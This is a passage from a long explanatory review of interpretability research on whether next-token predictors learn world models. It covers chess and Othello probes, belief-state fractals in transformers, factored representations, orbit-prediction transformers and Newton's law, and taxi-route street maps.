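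He also tested whether the network uses this estimate. He computed a direction for skill by subtracting the network's average activity in games between weak players from its average in games between strong players. When games began with 20 random moves, the larger network beat Stockfish 16.7% of the time. Adding the skill direction to the network's activity raised this to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered it to 5.9%. Karvonen suggests that a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between weak players, so the network predicts weak moves. From the normal starting position, adding the direction helped much less, raising the win rate from 69.6% to 72.3%.

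Networks trained on human games can still fail on unfamiliar ones. Yehezkel Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, trained transformers on Othello and chess games played to win, then tested them on random legal games. They derived a causal structure for each sequence from the network's attention. Where attention encoded such a structure with high confidence, the next move was likely to be legal, and where the network produced illegal moves, it had failed to capture one. So a network may build a usable model for some sequences and not for others. (Whether a network falls back on the board when it learns a new task is a further question, which needs a different test.)

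### A fractal in the residual stream

In Othello and chess, the list of moves determines the board, so an ideal observer always knows the position. Other processes leave even an ideal observer uncertain. According to the theory of optimal prediction, a good predictor of these processes should track belief states. Shai and colleagues tested this on small processes for which they could calculate every belief exactly.

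One of them, Mess3, has three hidden states, called A, B and C here after the token each most often emits. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, or each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075. An observer who starts with no information and sees the token A assigns probability 0.85 to state A. If the next token is B, the probabilities become 0.36 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.05 for C. If B comes first and then A, the probabilities for states A and B are swapped.

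Each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Seeing a token moves every point towards one corner and squeezes the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. The next token squeezes that copy again. After many tokens, the reachable points form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself. This particular fractal would be unlikely to appear in a network by accident.

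Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on ten-token sequences from this process. They recorded the residual stream for every possible input and used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection that best matched the true beliefs. The fractal appeared in this projection, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A regression from 64 numbers to three might find a pattern that isn't there, so they ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually as the loss fell during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and used it to plot the other 80%. Finally, they shuffled which belief went with which input. The regression then put every point in the middle of the triangle, so it can't produce the fractal from unrelated activity.

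However, a network that represented only its next prediction could also have produced this first result. In Mess3, every belief gives different probabilities for the next token, and a simple linear formula converts between the two, so such a network would contain much the same pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, Shai and colleagues needed a process in which different beliefs lead to the same next prediction.

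The experiment used random-random-XOR, the process from Goldstein's hand-built example, in which two random bits determine the third. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle begins can hold 36 different beliefs about its five hidden states, and many of these give the same probabilities for the next bit. If the network kept only the information it needed to predict the next bit, it would represent those beliefs identically.

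Shai and colleagues found that the network did not merge the beliefs. They measured the distance between each pair of beliefs in the network, and compared these distances with those between the true beliefs and those between the next-token probabilities. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's distances (an R² of 0.95), and distances between the next-token probabilities for only 31%. Some agreement with the true beliefs was expected, because the regression that located the beliefs in the network was fitted to them, but the regression could not have separated beliefs that the network had merged.

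Shai and colleagues found the beliefs about the XOR process only when they joined the residual streams from all the layers. No single layer contained them, so a researcher who probed one layer at a time would have missed them. Their absence from the final layer makes sense because the network has to output only the next token, and by that point it can discard distinctions that don't affect that token.

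By the definitions used here, the result establishes readable state. Shai and colleagues didn't edit the beliefs to see whether the predictions changed, and they acknowledge that they didn't show a circuit (a set of components that performs a particular calculation) for updating the beliefs.

### How attention approximates the update

The exact update is hard for a transformer because each new belief depends on the one before, while attention takes in all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines single-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3 and explains how they handle this mismatch.

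In these networks, attention treats each token as a separate piece of evidence and adds the pieces up:

approximate belief = π + Σ [P(state now | token s) − π]

Here π is the belief before any tokens, one third for each state, and the sum runs over the tokens seen so far. Each term is the correction the observer would make after learning only that token. Older tokens matter less because the process may have changed state since. If the chance of moving to each of the other states is x, the correction for a token n steps back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ.

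One version they studied has x = 0.15 and emits the matching token 60% of the time. The formula then closely matches the exact results for short sequences but overweights long runs of the same token, because it counts each repetition as new evidence.

| Tokens seen | Exact belief in state A | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AB | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| AA | 0.73 | 0.75 |
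| AAA | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| a long run of A | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Piotrowski and colleagues derived from this formula what the network's components should look like, and the trained networks largely agreed. A token's attention weight depended almost entirely on its distance and decayed at about the predicted rate. The vectors that attention added pointed towards the corners of a triangle, with one corner for each token. After attention, the residual stream contained a fractal that matched the approximate formula and differed from the fractal of exact beliefs. The MLP then transformed it into the exact one.

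If x is greater than one third, each of the other states is more likely to come next than the current one, and 1 − 3x is negative. The formula then predicts that a token should count for its state at one distance and against it at the next. Attention weights can't be negative, so one attention head, the unit that computes a single set of weights, can't produce this alternation. Networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. Networks with two heads didn't have this problem, because the heads added vectors pointing in opposite directions.

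This is much stronger evidence of a mechanism than a probe alone, because Piotrowski and colleagues predicted the network's weights as well as its contents. But the result covers one family of processes, and the match is closest when tokens are only moderately informative. The method can't work in the same form for the XOR process, where an earlier bit by itself carries no information about the current state, so all its corrections are zero. Only combinations of bits are informative, and a sum of separate corrections leaves them out.

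In some processes, attention can compute the state exactly. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes transformers that predict the steps of a random walk on a grid. The walk must end at a set point after 20 steps, so the probabilities for the next step depend on the walker's position and how much time is left. Attention in these networks averages all the earlier moves with about equal weight. The network represents left and right as vectors pointing in opposite directions, and does the same for up and down, so the average is the walker's position divided by the number of steps taken. This average and a code for the time are all an ideal predictor needs.

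In one version, obstacles were placed so that three different positions had identical probabilities for the next step but different futures. The transformers still represented these positions separately, as they had done with beliefs about the XOR process. *Grid Walkers* suggests that averaging the moves is the easiest way for attention to get the information it needs, and that the average also contains the whole position. If so, the result doesn't show that training forced the transformers to prepare for later predictions. Sixty recurrent networks trained on the same walks predicted just as well and also represented the position, but it was mixed with other information rather than cleanly separated at one stage. How easily we can read a world model may therefore depend on the type of network as well as on the data.

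### Separate subspaces for separate parts

A full list of beliefs about ordinary text wouldn't fit in a residual stream, because the number of possible hidden states grows exponentially with the number of parts the text depends on. If a text depends on the weather and a football match, each with three possible states, there are nine combinations. A general belief about them takes eight numbers, because the nine probabilities add up to one. Each further part with three states triples the number of combinations.

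However, if evidence about the match has no bearing on the weather, an observer can keep two separate beliefs of two numbers each and multiply them when necessary. This works only if the parts remain independent once the observer has seen the tokens. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers represent the parts separately in this way.

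Five small processes ran side by side, each of which takes two numbers to track. At every step, one of 432 tokens encoded all five outputs. For example, a token might stand for output 2 from the first process, output 0 from the second, and so on. The tokens were arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the data indicated that they had parts. A joint representation of all five processes would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored one, which tracks each process separately, would vary in 5 × 2 = 10.

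The transformers learned the factored form. Before training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream. By the end, 11 were enough, whereas the joint code would need 135. Larger networks also learned the factored form, even though they had room for all 242 dimensions. Linear regression recovered the beliefs about each of the five processes.

To find out where each part was stored, Shai and colleagues varied the outputs of one process while holding the other four fixed, and noted the directions in which the residual stream changed. If the five resulting subspaces didn't overlap, their dimensions would add up to the dimension of their combined space. They added up to 14, but the combined space had 12 dimensions, so the subspaces were nearly separate. The vectors for individual tokens were already divided this way before any layer had processed them.

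They then made the factored form inaccurate by replacing each true token, with some probability, with a random one. An observer can't tell whether a given token is genuine, and a genuine token gives information about all five processes at once. The beliefs about the processes therefore depend on each other, and five separate beliefs lose information that a joint belief would keep. The networks' representations nevertheless shrank to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps, whatever the amount of noise. They stayed at that size when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

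Shai and colleagues interpret this as an inductive bias towards dividing the world into parts, strong enough to reduce accuracy for a while. We would also see this order of events if gradient descent learned the largest regularities first, since the separate processes explain most of the data and the links between them explain little. Either way, the networks learned to represent the parts, although their training didn't specify that there were any. Recurrent networks did so too, though the parts were less distinct in wider ones.

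This makes it more plausible that a large language model could hold beliefs about many things at once. It is weaker evidence that predictors represent information about the distant future, because in these processes each part's belief corresponds exactly to the probabilities for its own next output. The experiment therefore had no equivalent of the XOR test.

### Looking for beliefs in language models

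Nobody can write down the hidden states of English, so researchers can't calculate the correct beliefs and compare them with a language model's activity. They can instead look for the expected shape in that activity without knowing in advance what it represents. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) applies this approach to Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google.

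A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Levinson took a dictionary of 16,384 directions from one layer of Gemma and grouped those that occupied similar regions. He found thirteen groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, as beliefs about three or more states would.

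A group of directions can fill a triangle without representing a belief, because each direction might respond to a different kind of text and cover a different part of the triangle. Levinson reasoned that if a position in the triangle represents a mixture of possibilities, it should predict the model's next-token probabilities better than any single direction does. Five of the thirteen groups passed this test, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. The test somewhat favours the triangle, because a position in it takes at least two numbers and a single direction is only one. Since the random groups failed, this advantage probably isn't enough to pass the test, though three groups is a small comparison.

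The most promising group appeared to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. It was the only group that passed the prediction test and also did well when Levinson pushed the model's activity towards a corner and checked whether the new text matched. The text matched 42% of the time on average, but one of the random groups reached 36%. The second-person corner was hard to identify even in unaltered text, and inside the triangle the position predicted worse than a single direction did. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and says they do not prove that the model is tracking hidden states.

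In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a hidden variable whose true value he controlled. He had a smaller Gemma model write ordinary text while he pushed its activity in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens, then moved to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. He produced 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. They read more or less like normal writing, and each token carried only a faint trace of the variable.

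Jerpelea knew the rule and had access to the model that wrote the text, so he could calculate what an ideal observer would believe at every token. That observer would identify the active direction 76% of the time. He then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone. A linear probe on this network predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with about one time in eight for guessing.

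Jerpelea trained a second network on text in which the variable could jump to any of the other seven directions, so there was no ring to learn. Tested on the original documents, it reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the first network's score therefore came from recognising the style of the recent text, which doesn't require knowing how the variable moves. Only the remaining 0.08 is evidence that the first network learned this. The two networks scored the same in the opening part of each document, before the variable first changed, as we'd expect if the difference came from knowing which changes were possible.

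The two networks also arranged the eight states differently. Jerpelea averaged the first network's activity for each state, using only those opening parts so that traces of a previous state couldn't create a circle. He then measured how well the averages fitted a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best in the first network, but ranked somewhere in the middle in the second and in a third trained on unaltered text. In the first network, the circle accounted for 38% of the variation between the averages, so it wasn't the main way the network organised the states.

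Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that belief tracking survives in something like natural language. The network had to learn grammar, vocabulary and subject matter at the same time, and it still learned to track a variable that made very little difference to any one token. But this was a single variable with eight states and simple rules, and the network tracked it much less accurately than the toy transformers tracked theirs. The evidence is also correlational, because Jerpelea didn't edit the represented belief.

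The board-game experiments, by contrast, show that networks use what they represent, but only in worlds where the rules are exact and the moves determine the board. No one in these studies has changed a belief inside a language model and found that its next-token probabilities shifted by the amount Bayes' rule requires. As a different next step, Jerpelea proposes estimating from a public training corpus how some natural variable, perhaps a syntactic one, changes from token to token, and then predicting how a language model trained on that corpus will arrange the variable's values.

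## Does accurate prediction show that a model has found the underlying law?

A network can track the state of a process without having found the law behind it. Similarly, astronomers predicted the planets' motion well for many centuries before anyone could explain it.

### Three ways to predict a planet

In the second century, Ptolemy placed each planet on a small circle, or epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle. With enough circles of suitable sizes and speeds, this method can approximate almost any repeating path, so its success reveals little about planets in particular. The Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device of bronze gears, also predicted events in the sky without any account of their causes. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) compares the mechanism with neural networks that predict fluid flow, often more accurately than conventional solvers, without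 explicitly representing the mechanics.

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler replaced the circles in earlier models of planetary motion with ellipses that have the Sun at one focus. He also found that the square of a planet's period (the time it takes to go round the Sun) is proportional to the cube of half the ellipse's longest diameter. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes this as compression, because a few numbers for each orbit can replace a thick book of positions.

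Kepler took the ellipse as a basic fact. Newton, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, derived it from a force that weakens with the square of the distance:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the Sun's mass, r the distance between them and G a constant. Keeping a planet on a circular orbit with period T takes a force of 4π²m₁r/T². Setting the two expressions equal gives

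T² = 4π²r³ / (G m₂)

This is Kepler's rule for a circle, but now the constant of proportionality is explained by the mass of the central body. Astronomers can therefore calculate the mass of any planet that has a moon. They can also predict what would happen in situations nobody has observed. If the Sun suddenly became five per cent heavier, the Earth would move onto a smaller ellipse and the year would shrink to about 332 days. Astronomers couldn't predict this from Kepler's laws, which don't include the Sun's mass.

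Even a successful prediction of something new doesn't prove that a rule is a law. In 1772, Johann Bode published a rule that, in modern form, puts the planets after Mercury at 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ times the Earth's distance from the Sun, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts how the discovery of Uranus soon afterwards seemed to confirm the rule. It predicted a planet at 19.6, close to Uranus's actual distance of 19.2. But the rule puts the next planet at 38.8, and Neptune is at 30.1. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 by using Newton's law of gravity to work out what was pulling Uranus off its expected path.

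### Theories that fit the same evidence

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a theory when the same evidence fits an incompatible rival equally well. Often the rivals agree only about the observations made so far, and further observations can decide between them. For example, Kepler's ellipse and Newton's law of gravitation predict almost the same path for one light planet around a star, but different paths when a second planet is heavy enough to disturb the first.

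Some rival theories may agree about every possible observation, as Newton-Smith argues in Newton-Smith and Lukes's *The Underdetermination of Theory by Data*. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives a well-known example. Newton believed in absolute space, a fixed background against which everything moves or rests. The solar system as a whole might be at rest in this space or drifting through it at a constant velocity. Newton's laws predict the same relative motions either way, so no observation could tell us which is true. Different hidden Markov models that generate identical sequences are also rivals of this kind.

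Van Fraassen holds that science aims only at theories that are "empirically adequate" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*). An empirically adequate theory is right about everything observable, whether or not its unobservable parts exist. Someone who doubts that forces are real can still prefer Newton's theory to Kepler's, because Newton's is right about more of what we can observe. Empirical adequacy is much harder to achieve than a low training loss, since a network trained on the positions of planets has to be right about only one kind of observation.

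Scientists also choose between theories by their simplicity. One measure of simplicity is description length, which is the length of the model plus the length of the data when encoded using the model. Next-token loss corresponds only to the second part, because the negative logarithm of a token's probability is the length of an ideal code for that token. A network that predicted orbits with thousands of special rules could therefore have the same loss as one that used a single law.

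### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has moved from Kepler's kind of model to Newton's. (A foundation model is a large network that developers train once, usually on prediction, and then adapt to many tasks.) In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the question was whether AI has made this leap yet, not whether it ever could.

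The team simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a star of between half and five times the Sun's mass. They left out the planets' slight pull on each other, so every path was an exact ellipse. They recorded each system as a sequence of positions, taken either every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and used one token per bin. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token.

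On new systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets usually move little between observations. Judging by the errors that Vafa and colleagues report, repeating the last position would score about 0.998. But the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this rule's, and still about 1,000 times smaller when it predicted 100 steps ahead.

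The researchers then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a small dataset, to output the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its path. A network that already calculated with Newton's law should have learned this from a few examples. But when they gave it the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of the solar system's eight planets, it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

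For a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in 9,000 systems and collected its answers for others. They then applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran this search on five samples of 1,000 answers. Newton's formula is proportional to m₁m₂/r², but the searches returned these:

| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's forces |
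|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

To check the method, the researchers estimated the same forces by averaging the known forces for the two most similar states. Symbolic regression on these estimates found Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the answers of one fine-tuned network. If those answers follow no short formula, a search for short formulas will fit chance features of each sample and return a different formula each time. The table is therefore good evidence that the network didn't apply Newton's law, but little evidence of what it did instead.

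The test also depended on each planet's mass, which its orbit hardly reveals. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but the planet also needs proportionally more force to turn it, so its mass makes almost no difference to its path. Even a physicist couldn't calculate the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal the masses, and it still produced a false law, m₁/exp(r). In the test on our own solar system, they had rescaled the forces in each orbit, which removed the effect of the planet's mass. So this objection weakens the evidence from the five formulas but doesn't explain the other failures.

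### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe, to find which rules a network tends to learn from a few examples of a new task. A network with a given world model should tend to learn rules that depend only on that model's states.

They illustrate this with a walker on a line of up to five positions. The walker starts at position 1, can't step off either end, and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. The histories "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2. The researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled histories, and record the labels it gives to other histories. They do this 100 times, each time starting from the original network with new random labels.

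The probe produces two scores. The score for respecting states is high if the network gives the same label to histories that lead to the same position. The score for distinguishing states is high if, over many sets of labels, the network treats histories that lead to different positions differently. A perfect network would score 1 on both, and an uninformative one would score 0. Both scores are necessary because a network that gave every history the label 0 would respect states perfectly without distinguishing any of them.

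The table gives results for the line with five positions and for Othello, where the state is the whole board. An LSTM is an older type of recurrent network, and Mamba-2 is a newer alternative to the transformer. The "untrained" networks started from random weights and learned only the labels.

| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
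| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on next tokens | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on next tokens | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, trained on next tokens | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Next-token training helped all these networks respect positions on the line, but the transformer remained the weakest. In Othello, the trained transformer respected boards no better than the untrained one and distinguished them less well, yet its top prediction in ordinary play was a legal move 99.9% of the time. On the line, every network's top prediction was always legal, but that shows little because staying put is legal everywhere, and a network that always predicted it would have a perfect score.

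For orbits, where states vary continuously, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 100 datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' positions, velocities and masses. They compared its outputs with those of a model that received the true state. The transformer often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar states.

### States that allow the same next moves

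To find out what the networks relied on instead, Vafa and colleagues looked at states that allow the same next moves. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow every move, and in Othello, two different boards may have the same legal moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing Othello boards was 0.46 when their legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. On the line, the corresponding scores were 0.63 and 0.71. All five types of network in the study scored lower when the legal moves were the same. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the entire board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

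These results are consistent with the theory that an optimal predictor distinguishes states with different futures. The networks still distinguished many boards with the same legal moves, but gave those differences less weight when they learned a new task.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how training can produce this pattern. Training strengthens information at one position in a sequence if it helps to predict the next token. It can also strengthen information that attention will use at later positions. And because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, a calculation that is useful at one position will tend to be carried out at others. The first of these influences doesn't apply to an Othello square that has no effect on the next legal moves.

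Rofin and colleagues estimated how much each influence contributed over a whole training run. Their measure of the total push towards representing a square was between 12 and 19 for squares that affected the next legal moves, and between 4 and 10 for the others. Linear probes were also more accurate for the first group. So next-token training also teaches a network about the rest of the board, but less strongly.

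Even this uneven knowledge helped with new tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to report which colour had more discs. The transformer reached 95.6% accuracy when it had first been trained on next-token prediction, compared with 75.4% when it started from random weights. Networks that scored better on the inductive bias probe also tended to do better on this task and two similar ones.

### Ellipses or forces

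Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the way Vafa and colleagues set up the orbit experiment kept the transformer from learning forces. Their first objection is to the 7,000 bins. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring bins are no more alike than any other two, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the token vectors of the original orbit transformer and recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using these probes, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. They then trained small transformers on sine waves with different numbers of bins V and training tokens D. The error of the map, 1 − R², was approximately

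0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning forces, which depend on distances. That seems too strong, since the transformer still predicted positions almost perfectly. It must have had accurate information about positions, perhaps in a non-linear form, which Liu and colleagues accept is possible in principle. The bins may have made distances harder to learn, but not impossible.

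Liu and colleagues next trained transformers directly on continuous coordinates. When a network continued an orbit from its own predictions, small errors built up, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens for every size of dataset. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than tokens on large datasets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had preferred tokens.

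These changes alone didn't produce a precise representation of forces. That came when Liu and colleagues reduced the number of past positions that the network could see:

| Past positions | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

For short time steps, Newton's laws give the next position from the last two:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

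The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends the path towards the star. A network given only two positions therefore needs the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, it can instead find the ellipse they lie on and continue along it. At intermediate lengths, probing showed a gradual change from forces to ellipses.

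The network with the long context predicted better because, as Liu and colleagues explain, an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. They got a network to calculate forces by withholding information it could have used to lower its loss.

When a single planet orbits a star of known mass, its ellipse, its place on that ellipse and its direction of travel determine its position and velocity, and vice versa. Both descriptions sort histories into the same causal states, so a perfect predictor could use either. Next-token loss doesn't favour forces over the ellipse here, and with noisy data it favours the ellipse. We therefore can't fault a network for failing to find Newton's law when its task didn't require it.

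Liu and colleagues also gave every star the same mass. The planet's acceleration then depended only on its position, so the network could calculate it without representing the star's mass. In the orbits that Vafa and colleagues simulated, the stars had different masses. Inferring the mass takes at least three positions, because two don't show how sharply the path bends. A model with a context of two positions would therefore predict poorly on that data. *NewtPhys* (2026) found a similar limitation in vision models trained only on scenes with the Earth's gravity. When gravity changed, small decoders attached to these models still found its direction, but their estimates of its strength were far off.

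Liu and colleagues only probed their networks, so they didn't show that the networks use the forces or the ellipses. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, show that a network can contain such information without using it. They trained networks to predict the next state of several physical systems and probed them for conserved quantities, which stay constant as a system moves. They then replaced the probed component with the one from another example to see whether the prediction changed to match.

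In the system with Kepler orbits, the probe recovered the energy with an R² of 0.80, but the correlation between the change in energy and the change in the prediction was −0.02. For angular momentum in a related system, the figures were 0.99 and 0.02. An orbit's energy determines the size of its ellipse, so a network can represent one of Kepler's quantities without using it to predict. Liao and Cao acknowledge that copies of the information elsewhere may have hidden some use of it. Most of their networks also received the full state, which made the energy redundant. The long-context network received only noisy positions, so the ellipse would have been more useful to it. An intervention on that network could show whether it used the ellipse.

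### What a failure after fine-tuning shows

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so a network that fails afterwards may never have learned the law, may have learned it but not applied it to the new task, or may have had its knowledge of the law damaged by the fine-tuning. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning caused such damage in the orbit experiment. They repeated the experiment and fitted a linear probe for the force to the transformer before fine-tuning it. In new systems, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network's predictions. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's correlation was about −0.9, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away.

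A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the original network had already done part of the force calculation. After fine-tuning, the parts that had changed most carried less information about the planet's speed and distance. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the test on our own solar system, but not the test that produced the five formulas, for which Vafa and colleagues used thousands of systems with different stars.

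The original network didn't contain a clean version of Newton's law either. The probe's average error was 24.5%, and the best formula for the probe's output was 0.1/r² plus a remainder that contained sines, much like the formulas that Internò and colleagues dismiss as artefacts of fine-tuning. Because force increases as distance decreases, a network that tracked only distance would also contain much information about force. The probe shows that fine-tuning can hide what a network represents, but not that the network predicted orbits by calculating forces.

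Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more beforehand than it had. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted simulated supernovae poorly. Probes on the frozen networks recovered almost no information about the energy of the explosion, with correlations of at most about 0.2. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, which suggests that the network learned the task from the fine-tuning data rather than relying on what it already represented.

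In a small test without fine-tuning, Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of 450 moments, without saying that these numbers were forces. The models' estimates for the other moments were mostly poor, although all three could have stated Newton's law if asked. This shows that a model can be able to state a law without recognising where it applies.

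The Othello results are compatible in a similar way. When researchers edit the board that Othello-GPT represents, its predicted moves change to match, so it uses the board for the task it was trained on. The inductive bias probe tests whether a network also uses the board when it learns a new task from a few examples, and a network can fail this test even if it passes the editing test. The editing test matters more for whether the network has a world model in the sense used here, while the probe matters more to scientists who hope to train a network on observations and then apply it to new problems, as Newton's successors did with his law.

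In both sets of simulated orbits, every planet followed an exact ellipse. An experiment on forces would be more informative if the orbits deviated from ellipses. If heavy planets disturbed each other, or a star lost mass partway through a sequence, a network would have to represent how the motion changes to keep its loss low. Researchers could then change the network's representation of a star's mass and see whether the predicted path bends by the amount that Newton's law requires.

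## Does a model that makes impossible turns lack a map of the streets?

A year before the orbit experiment, some of the same researchers tested whether transformers trained on taxi routes learn the streets of Manhattan. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". Two years later, another team looked inside one of these networks and found an accurate street map. The two teams agree about much of what the network does, but they tested for different things.

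### Taxi routes as sequences

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each ride was a sequence that gave the starting intersection, the destination, the moves in order (each in one of eight directions, such as north or north-east) and a token marking the end. The networks received these sequences but never the map.

The researchers trained separate networks on three kinds of route: shortest paths between places where real taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers, shortest paths after random changes to the length of each street to imitate traffic, and random walks. For each random walk, they chose a starting point and a length, followed streets at random, and recorded the endpoint as the destination. The destination therefore appears at the start of the sequence, even though the turns were not chosen to reach it.

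All three networks did well on the usual tests. Their top prediction was a legal move almost 100% of the time, compared with 3% for an untrained network. Linear probes recovered the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of intersections.

Legal moves are weak evidence of a map, as with the walker on a line. Vafa and colleagues describe a game like Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that chose columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

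### Two routes to the same corner

Suppose two taxis have the same destination and reach the same corner, one by driving east and then north, the other by driving north and then east. The same routes are now open to both, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for each.

The sequence compression test checks this. The researchers sampled 30 complete continuations from the network after the first route, then measured the probability the network gave each move in them after the second route. The pair failed if any move fell below 1%.

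The sequence distinction test compares taxis at different corners. The first taxi might be able to go north and then west, while the second can't because the street it would reach is one-way eastbound. "North, west" then distinguishes the two corners, although "north" alone is legal at both. Recall is the share of these distinguishing continuations that the network accepts at the first corner and rejects at the second. Precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that are real.

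These tests group routes much as causal states group pasts, but by which continuations are possible and not by how probable they are.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network distinguished different corners, but it treated two routes to the same corner differently in half the pairs. Its compression score was perfect when Vafa and colleagues checked only the first move of each continuation.

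The scores also depend on the 1% threshold. With a threshold of 0.01%, the random-walk network scored 0.79 on compression and still scored 0.97 on recall. At one in a million, compression rose to 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11, because the network then accepted almost anything. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network's map is incoherent at every threshold, but at 0.01% the map looks much better than the main result suggests.

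### Flyovers and detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew a street map from 6,400 rides generated by the random-walk network. They used real streets wherever a ride followed them. When a ride included an impossible move, their program added whichever new street let the ride continue for longest. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers.

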